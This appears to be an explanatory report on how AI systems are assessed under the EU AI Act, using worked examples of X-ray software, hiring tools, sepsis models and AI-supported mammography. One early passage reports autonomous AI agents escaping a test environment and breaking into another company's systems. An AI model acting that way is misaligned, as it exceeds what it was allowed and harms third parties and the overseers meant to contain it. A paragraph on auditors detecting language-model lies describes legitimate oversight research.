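The X-ray software could have a comparable fault. Suppose it has learned to recognise the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because many of the training images showed patients who already had one. It will then do well on similar test images and badly on untreated patients, for whom the alarm matters most. A black-box tester will find the fault only if they think to test untreated patients separately. A white-box analysis might show that the pixels around the tube drive the result. But an assessor who looked through the training images could also notice the tubes, without examining the model.

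The criticism therefore applies less to Annex VII than its late and restricted access to the model suggests. The annex puts documents, data and an audit of the developer's methods first, and outside auditors have usually lacked these forms of outside-the-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the most advanced general AI systems, reports that third parties often get only black-box access and that even this depends on the developer's goodwill.

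After autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers had six days to investigate. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A notified body, by contrast, has legal rights to evidence and can withhold a certificate that the provider needs.

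The last-resort rule is harder to defend. White-box methods are most valuable for finding failures that ordinary tests miss, but when ordinary tests miss a failure, they look sufficient, and the assessor has no grounds for a reasoned request. A notified body might instead argue from the nature of the claim. If a provider says that tiny alterations to an image cannot mislead its software, the assessor can reply that gradient-based attacks are a much stronger test of this than any practical number of queries. It is not yet clear whether providers will accept this reading of "insufficient".

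*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes a lower requirement, arguing that an informative audit needs at least black-box access because this provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. Under Annex VII, a body satisfied with the file need not use even this access to run the software. For diagnostic software, this is arguably a bigger weakness than the restriction on access to parameters.

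Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support the same conclusion for claims about a system's outputs. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the model's interior. In one task, the auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, once the auditing network was fairly large. Access to the interior reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sensitivity is also calculated from outputs, so another 500 well-labelled X-rays would probably help a notified body check the 92% claim more than the parameters would.

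Access mattered far more when the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer, who replied to some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals. A notified body can guard against this kind of cheating more simply by installing the software on its own computer and entering the X-rays itself.

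The third task was to detect lies by large language models, and access to a model's internals helped more than a large amount of extra data. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors with 100 conversations and one internal layer of the model scored 0.92, slightly better than auditors with 3,000 conversations and no internal layer. The best-equipped auditors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. An assessor who obtained a language model's parameters would still need to know that the detection tool works for the kind of failure being assessed.

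These results may not fully apply to notified bodies. The models in the first two tasks had five inputs each, while an X-ray has millions of pixels. Goyal and colleagues also did not vary access to documentation and development logs, the main part of a notified body's evidence, so their experiments don't show how useful that evidence is.

### What medical notified bodies ask for

Notified bodies for medical devices have assessed AI for years, and their papers give some idea of how they will work under the AI Act. The most comprehensive is *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a 28-page questionnaire that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, publishes with its German counterpart, IG-NB. It covers a device's whole life, from the developers' qualifications to decommissioning, with sections on collecting and labelling data, training and evaluating the model, and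 testing whether people can use the product.

Most of the questions begin "Does the manufacturer". They cover whether the manufacturer identifies the AI skills that each role requires, describes the patients, including those for whom the device is unsuitable, and has compared AI with other methods. They also cover whether it has assessed the risk that the training data do not match the real patients, or that someone will use the device on a different population. One question concerns the working environment, including stress, shift work and frequently changing colleagues.

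Team-NB and IG-NB place requirements on processes rather than products because they believe that only a process-oriented approach can make AI devices safe. This is sensible, since no test can cover every patient and a company with sound procedures will catch many errors that an assessor would never see. But the X-ray company could produce a careful, signed analysis of the mismatch between its training data and its patients, conclude that the risk is small, and be wrong. Someone would have to look at the data or run the software to discover the error.

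The two associations do not consider devices that keep learning in use to be certifiable, unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the limits of their original validation. Their reason is that a device's performance generally changes as it learns, and manufacturers have found it difficult to prove that the changed device still conforms.

The questionnaire is voluntary and may not be complete, but manufacturers have reason to prepare for it. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, has a guide for small companies and start-ups based on the notified bodies' questions, with advice on how to meet and document each point.

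None of this is yet a method for checking AI Act requirements. The two associations left the Act's specific requirements to a later revision, although they expect considerable overlap with what they already ask. The December 2024 version was still the active one on the list of position papers that Team-NB (2026) updated on 30 June.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which member states coordinate their supervision of medical devices, and the AI Board, its counterpart under the AI Act, have issued joint, non-binding guidance (MDCG 2025-6, AIB 2025-1). The guidance, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) & In vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR)* (2025), answers common questions from manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities about applying these regulations together with the AI Act. It predates the new Article 43(3), so readers have to check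 its answers on conformity assessment against the amended text.

The draft standard prEN 18285 may eventually make examinations more uniform. According to VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), it specifies the types of evidence needed for each requirement and advises notified bodies on how deep an audit should go and how to take samples. At present, when examining the X-ray company, one competent body could reasonably compare the patient lists and reread 300 images, while another could just as reasonably accept the datasheet.

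Data may be the main obstacle to the deeper examination. Team-NB expects its members to need access to manufacturers' datasets in many cases, and warns that the necessary security measures and data protection agreements might be too demanding for both sides. The bodies also need well-documented data from an independent source for their own tests. Team-NB thinks the European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for sharing health data, could help, but did not expect it to be ready by August 2027, when the AI Act's rules for medical devices were then due to apply. Those rules have since been postponed by a year, to August 2028. A notified body that has no X-rays of its own by then will have to find a hospital willing to share some or ask the provider for more. A provider that first reported results only from its best hospital could again choose which images to supply.

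## What the AI system is measured against

Once an assessor has confirmed that the X-ray software flags 460 of 500 collapsed lungs, she needs a requirement to compare that figure with. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, set no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate.

### The seven articles

| Article | What an assessor can check directly | What needs a judgement |
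|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Whether the provider defined its measures and thresholds before testing | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| 10, data | Whether the provider recorded where the data came from and examined them for bias | Whether the data are "sufficiently representative" |
| 11, technical documentation | Whether the file existed before the sale and has every part listed in Annex IV | Whether it is clear |
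| 12, logging | Whether the system records events automatically | Which events are "relevant" |
| 13, instructions | Whether they state the system's accuracy and known limits | Whether the system is "sufficiently transparent" for its users |
| 14, human oversight | Whether a person can stop the system | Whether people can oversee it "effectively" |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Whether the instructions declare the level of accuracy and the measure used | Whether that level is "appropriate" |

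Most entries in the middle column concern whether something exists, such as a log, a document or a stop button, while the right-hand column covers how good it is.

The most precise rules apply only to remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face. The system must log when each use starts and ends, which database it searched and which input produced a match. An assessor could test this logging in an afternoon. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

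She would need much longer to check whether the test set is "sufficiently representative." Suppose the X-ray company's test set holds 10,000 images, of which 600 show patients over 80, and one in five of the hospital's patients is that old. The test set doesn't have to match the hospital's patients. But if 2% of the 600 images show a collapsed lung, the sensitivity for that age group is based on 12 cases, and each missed case lowers it by about eight percentage points. Article 10 does not settle whether 12 cases are enough.

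The legislators left these requirements vague because the same seven articles apply to exam grading, face searches and lift doors. An error rate of 1% would be excellent for software that sorts X-rays but alarming for a sensor that checks whether a lift's doorway is clear.

### Who sets the number

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a provider tests its system against thresholds that it sets itself. It must define them before testing, and they must suit the system's intended purpose. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes standards for the AI Act. Its draft standard for Article 9, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

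Suppose the X-ray company sets its threshold at 75%, and the software flags 78% of the collapsed lungs in a well-designed test. The company has met its own criterion, but the software would miss 44 out of 200 patients with a collapsed lung. Software with a sensitivity of 92% would miss 16.

The notified body does not have to accept the 75%. The Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. CEN-CENELEC define this as developed technical capability, by which they mean generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. If several products on sale flag 90% or more on comparable X-rays, the assessor can argue that 75% is not "appropriate", ask for the reasoning behind it and refuse the certificate if the answer is poor. She can also check the records to see when the company chose the figure, because a threshold that first appears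 a day after the test was not defined beforehand.

An assessor is in a much weaker position when there are no competing systems to compare. A firm might sell the first system that detects amusement in cinema audiences and set its threshold at 70%. The assessor may feel that 80% would be right, but she has nothing to support that number, and the firm can appeal against a refusal. A cautious assessor will probably accept the 70% and concentrate on whether the system really reaches it.

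### Where the standards stand

Harmonised standards could supply some of the missing detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, from risk management and data to conformity assessment.

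JTC 21 drafts each standard, and national standards bodies and the public comment on it in an enquiry. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished text, which the Commission then reviews. A standard has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed these steps. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Both dates come from an entry in the Digital Policy Alert database, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's briefing dates the standard's publication to October, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had already announced it in July.

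A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gains a presumption of conformity, but only for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Article 17 is not one of the seven articles above. No standard with legal effect yet covers a system's accuracy or the data used to develop it.

The other standards are at different stages. The table combines the entries *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards institute; *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from CEN; and the list *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website.

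| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
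| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The table omits robustness because the Luxembourg list, which covers only the main projects, includes no European project on robustness. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, but following it creates no presumption of conformity.

The draft standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, covers internal control and the notified-body procedure. VDE expects it to include report templates, a division of roles between provider and assessor, and advice for notified bodies on audits, but the scope published by DIN names providers as the intended readers. Because the draft deals with procedure, it probably won't settle what level of accuracy is appropriate.

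EN 18286 reached the Official Journal almost a year after its enquiry opened in late 2025. At the same pace, the standards on risk management and bias would reach it in autumn 2027, perhaps only weeks before the requirements start to apply to biometrics and other Annex III uses on 2 December.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional measure: they skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A weak clause on test data may therefore take legal effect unchanged even if a hospital objects to it.

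The Commission could also write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider writing specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Processes and results

Even a complete set of standards might not give the assessor a number to test against. Suppose, by contrast, that a standard prescribes a result, such as a lift's brake stopping a descending car that carries 125% of its rated load. The tester loads the weights, runs the car down and applies the brake, and the car either stops or doesn't. Two testers working independently would record the same verdict without needing to know how the manufacturer runs its design department.

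EN 18286 and the draft on risk management prescribe processes. The draft has clauses on a policy for setting risk criteria, the competence of staff, a test plan and a review of the remaining risk. An assessor could confirm that the X-ray company had done all of this carefully and still settled on 75%.

The draft on computer vision fits neither description. Its title refers to evaluation methods, so it should tell companies how to measure accuracy. That would help buyers, who can compare one product's 92% with another's 88% only if both companies measured accuracy in the same way. But a measurement method alone does not set the minimum accuracy a product must reach.

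In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, welcomed EN 18286 for translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Such processes are useful, especially where no one can agree on a numerical requirement, because they make it harder for a company to improvise and leave records that investigators can read after an accident.

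In its checklist for reviewing standards, the European Commission wants the text to leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests to be reproducible, and the requirements to concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Read strictly, the checklist seems to rule out a standard that includes a clause on staff competence and lets each provider choose its own risk criteria. The Commission may not read it strictly, because Article 9 itself requires a process, and a standard for it can hardly avoid describing one. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems.

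An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that an AI system conforms. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international management-system standard, so its certifiers audit how an organisation manages its work with AI, not the product.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't even settle whether a provider meets the Act's quality management requirements. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. The draft European standard covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to the organisation. For example, a hiring tool that rejects qualified women may pose a serious risk to them but little risk to its maker's business. ISO/IEC 42001 can still help a company organise its work, and a notified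 body may find the resulting records useful.

### A hiring tool with two verdicts

Testing whether an AI system meets a requirement to limit bias is harder than testing a brake, even when everyone agrees on the figures. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a hiring tool, and the provider later establishes which were qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
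| Qualified | 400 | 200 |
| Invited to interview | 400 | 200 |
| Invited and qualified | 320 | 160 |

One reasonable measure of fairness compares interview rates. The tool invites 40% of the men and 20% of the women, so a woman's chance is half a man's. Under a rule of thumb from United States employment guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign, and the tool's ratio is well below that.

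Another reasonable measure compares only qualified applicants. The tool invites 320 of the 400 qualified men and 160 of the 200 qualified women, which is 80% of each group, so it passes.

Both calculations are correct, so more testing won't settle the matter. The provider also can't easily satisfy everyone by improving the tool. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that a qualified applicant gets an interview, and *f* the chance that an unqualified one does. The tool then invites a share *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of the group. If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the gap between their interview rates is the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). When *p* differs, the gap closes only if *t* equals *f*, which means the tool does not distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

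Which measure to use depends largely on how far one trusts the word "qualified". If it means holding a nursing licence, an employer has good reason to consider only applicants who have one. If it is based on ratings by managers who have underrated women for years, the figure of 200 already reflects their bias, and the second measure would hide that bias.

Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps against them, but it does not specify a measure of fairness. The draft standard on bias may not specify one either. According to DIN, its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification", which suggests that the provider would have a large say in what counts as bias. For a hiring tool, no outsider reviews that choice before the tool is sold. In biometrics a notified body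 does, and it may face the same question of what counts as bias when a face search wrongly matches members of one group more often but misses members of another more often.

The provider also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Data protection law normally restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so an employer could run the calculation on its own applicants.

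### The dispute over rights in standards

Critics argue that cases like this show why technical standards cannot capture fundamental rights. *Standardised bias*, an article on the role of European standards bodies in the AI Act, discusses the limits of standardisation in terms of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights.

A standard sets in advance what is acceptable for every product of a given type. Under EU equality law, however, a practice that puts women at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, which a court decides from the circumstances of each case. An interview rate of 20% for women might be lawful at a clinic that needs licensed surgeons and unlawful at a warehouse that prefers applicants without career breaks, so a standard could not set a single figure that would be right for both.

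Judging by their draft on risk management, the standards makers avoid setting the figure. The draft applies to risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and an annex covers how rights protection varies and how to set criteria for interference with rights. The annex is only informative, meaning it contains no requirements. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights and has already produced a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

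This answer is a large concession to the critics, because it leaves the provider to do the weighing that a court would otherwise do. Standards can still be useful here. A committee could require every provider of a hiring tool to report interview rates and the treatment of qualified applicants for each group, calculated in a prescribed way. An assessor could check that report, and a court could later decide whether the difference was justified. The committee cannot decide that in advance for every employer.

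Some critics question the legitimacy of harmonised standards because they become part of EU law but are written by private organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants name their clients.

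The European Commission replied that it reviews every standard before the standard takes legal effect, that anyone can comment during the enquiry, and that the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It considered industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical experts and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

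The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission has no official figures of its own, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert could be a consultant whose clients include a large technology company, and the campaigners wanted to find out about such ties. The other safeguards are more substantial, although Parliament can object only after the standard has taken effect.

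The Commission also argued that the public has no right to see drafts and minutes, because these are not yet law and disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in a letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) that the question was still open. In 2024, the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards, but it had not ruled on access to their drafts and minutes.

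The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and gave the standards a meaningful review before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures. DIN charges at least €173.40 for the German edition of the draft on risk management.

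## Whether a system can be shown to fulfil its intended purpose

A provider sets its own test thresholds, but they must suit the system's intended purpose. The provider also writes that purpose, and a narrow one is easier to satisfy. Suppose the X-ray software flags 95% of collapsed lungs when patients stand for the X-ray and 80% when they lie down. If the provider writes that the software is for X-rays of standing patients, it needs to test only those and can truthfully report 95%. But the hospital's most badly injured patients will be lying down, so a buyer who reads only the 95% figure will expect too much of the software.

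According to CEELM's *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, the concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law. It suits a lift, whose purpose is obvious. A hiring tool's purpose could be to "sort applications" or to "find the best candidates", and a provider would need far more evidence for the second.

The provider's freedom to define the intended purpose has limits. The definition that the European Commission reproduces includes sales materials, so if the provider promises faster treatment in a brochure, that becomes part of the purpose, and an assessor who sees the brochure can ask for evidence. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a radiographer on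 a busy night might well run the software on an X-ray of a patient lying down. The provider has to consider this, but it need not show that the software works on such X-rays. It could make the software reject them or, if that isn't feasible, put a warning in the instructions.

### What the law requires a provider to show

A system's test score, field performance and effect are easily confused. The X-ray software's test score is 460 out of 500, the share of collapsed lungs it flagged in the test set. Its field performance is the share of collapsed lungs it flags at the hospitals that buy it. Its effect is what it changes at those hospitals, such as how soon patients get treated.

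The AI Act clearly requires evidence of a system's test score, but its demands on field performance are weaker. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Article 10 adds that datasets must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". A company that sells to rural clinics therefore can't rely on X-rays from one university hospital if the two settings differ in ways that matter. Testing in real-world conditions is optional, so the company can meet the requirement by choosing its data well.

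The provider has to show that the system has a particular effect only if the provider included that effect in the intended purpose. If the purpose is "to flag signs of a collapsed lung", the software fulfils it by flagging those signs, whether or not anyone looks at the flags.

The medical devices law goes further by requiring a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and assesses clinical data to verify the device's safety, performance and clinical benefits when used as intended. A benefit must be measurable and relevant to patients, but it can be an outcome related to diagnosis. The maker of diagnostic software can therefore often argue that an accurate diagnosis is the benefit, and leave its effect on treatment to doctors.

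The manufacturer may also be able to rely on published studies of an equivalent device. For class III devices and implants, it must normally carry out a clinical investigation (a study on people), although the law allows exceptions and does not require a randomised trial. The provider of a hiring tool has no comparable duty to study the tool's use in real workplaces before selling it.

### From a test score to a purpose

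Suppose the X-ray company does claim that its software gets patients treated sooner, and offers the 92% as evidence. Its argument depends on four premises:

1. The test X-rays resemble those at the hospital.
2. The labels identify the condition that needs treatment.
3. Staff respond to the alarms as the company assumed.
4. Conditions at the hospital stay the same.

If one of these is false, patients may still get treated sooner, but the 92% is no longer good evidence that they will.

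Hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has cast doubt on all four premises. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model had no European certificate, but a provider in Europe would have to make the same argument from test results to performance in use.

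### Hospitals that differ from the test

Researchers usually grade such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When outsiders tested Epic's first model at other hospitals, its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Andrew Wong, then at the University of Michigan, led one of the best-known such studies in 2021.

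Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model before using it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alarm at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

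| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm score needed (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The AUROC at three of the four systems was within or above the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own, and Michigan's was just below it. The new version also outperformed the old one at all four. But the alarm threshold needed at Emory was more than twice the one needed at Michigan, so no single setting in an instruction manual would have suited both. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally.

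The last row of the table is important for judging whether the model fulfils its purpose. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores varied too much. They therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. If these patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%. Leaving them out is defensible, since an alarm may add little for someone who arrives obviously ill, but a hospital that bought the model "to detect sepsis" would want to know about the exclusion.

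The mix of patients can also raise a model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but about two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted through that department, whose cases are harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75. Both figures are correct, and a provider can quote the higher one if it defines the intended purpose broadly enough.

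### Models with the same score

A model with a high test score may still perform poorly in a hospital where conditions differ slightly from the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason. Developers usually train a model on part of a dataset and test it on another part chosen at random. A development process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on such a test. Which of these models the developer ends up with is more or less arbitrary, and they may behave quite differently when the data change.

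Suppose the X-ray company trains its model twice on the same images, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. Its test set contains 475 collapsed lungs from fixed scanners and 25 from portable ones. The first model flags 437 from the fixed scanners and 23 from the portable ones, while the second flags 445 and 15. Each flags 460 of the 500, so the company sees the same 92% detection rate for both. On a ward that uses only portable scanners, the first model would find 92% of collapsed lungs and the second 60%, if those proportions held. The company could not have detected this difference from its results if the test set had contained no portable X-rays.

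D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that performed equally well on ordinary tests and differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point. They then ran stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe a particular behaviour, and found evidence of underspecification in every application.

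Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in those images, so any model trained to maximise its score on them would tend to use it. Better data can fix that fault. With underspecification, the data may be sound but contain too little information to rule out the bad models.

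An assessor could ask the X-ray company to stress-test its software by reporting results separately for each type of scanner, or by testing it on images from a scanner that was not used in training. The company could also digitally remove the drainage tube from an X-ray of a lung that is still collapsed and check that the software still raises the alarm. These tests would expose many bad models, but only those with faults that somebody has thought of.

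For the same reason, one hospital's results can also tell another only so much. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the second sepsis model in August 2025. Where each organisation has tuned its own copy, a good result in Ohio is encouraging for a hospital in Georgia but does not replace a test there.

### Labels that stand in for the disease

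Sepsis has no simple laboratory test, so researchers infer it from a patient's records. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same patients and the same scores.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

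The number of cases more than doubles from one definition of sepsis to another. The definition under which the model performs best also depends on the measure. Its AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its alarms were most often right under Sepsis-3, which was used to train it and has the most cases. A provider could defend any of these definitions, and an assessor who recomputed the result would confirm it whichever definition the provider had picked.

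None of the definitions considers whether a warning tells the doctor something new, which is what a doctor wants from it. An alarm about a patient whom the doctor is already treating for sepsis can count as a success in the statistics even though it is useless to the doctor. Wong and colleagues thought that the first model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

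The second version does better here, though the evidence is mixed. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but it did not fall when they used orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop when they compared the model with the earliest sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. The model's correct alarms typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the health system. Doctors could act in that time, but the study did not test whether patients were treated any sooner.

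### People who have to act on the output

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a separate requirement, but oversight also affects how well a system performs. Let *s* be the share of collapsed lungs that the X-ray software flags, and *r* the share of those it misses that the radiologist finds herself. If she accepts every correct alarm, together they find a share *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* of all collapsed lungs.

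Suppose *s* is 92%, and a radiologist found 95% of cases before her hospital bought the software. If she reads unflagged X-rays carefully, she might find three-quarters of the cases that the software missed, which tend to be the difficult ones, bringing the total to 98%. If she comes to trust the software and finds only a quarter of them, the total drops to 94%. The same product, with the same test score, would have improved diagnosis in the first scenario and made it slightly worse in the second.

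False alarms can produce the opposite problem, because staff may stop responding. Epic's sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 scores above the alarm level to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alarms for some hours, as the researchers recommend, but the test score does not show that they need to.

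Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses in Thailand use the company's system for detecting diabetic eye disease, and reported several practical problems in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Some clinics could not darken the room enough, so photographs were poor and the system did not grade them. Slow internet connections made patients wait longer. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital. The model could grade good photographs accurately, but a test that began with them would not have revealed any of these problems.

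Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect users to have, and the context in which those users will presumably work. An assessor can therefore ask whether the X-ray company has watched radiologists use its software. A day of observation in a dark room in Munich would not have revealed the problems that arose in a bright room in Thailand, but it would have provided some evidence of how radiologists use the software.

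### Conditions that change with use

Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance at Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024, so the fourth premise held there in at least one respect. Patients, equipment and software may all change over longer periods. A system can also change the setting it operates in as soon as staff begin to use it.

Doctors at the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied saw the new model's alarms. The definition of sepsis used there required signs of organ failure, a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alarm led a doctor to treat an infection before any organ failed, the patient never met the definition, and a useful alarm counted as false. But an alarm could also prompt the culture and the antibiotics, and so help a doubtful case meet the definition. It is hard to tell which effect was larger, or whether either was large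 enough to matter.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running their model silently, with the scores hidden from doctors. This made their figures cleaner, but a silent test cannot show what doctors would do with the alarms. To measure the effect of using a system, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors have it with similar patients whose doctors do not.

### A trial that measured the purpose

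In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Screening is meant to find cancers early, so a useful measure of failure is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round.

According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

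Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, sensitivity was higher in the AI group than the control group's 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Radiologists had fewer mammograms to read with AI support.

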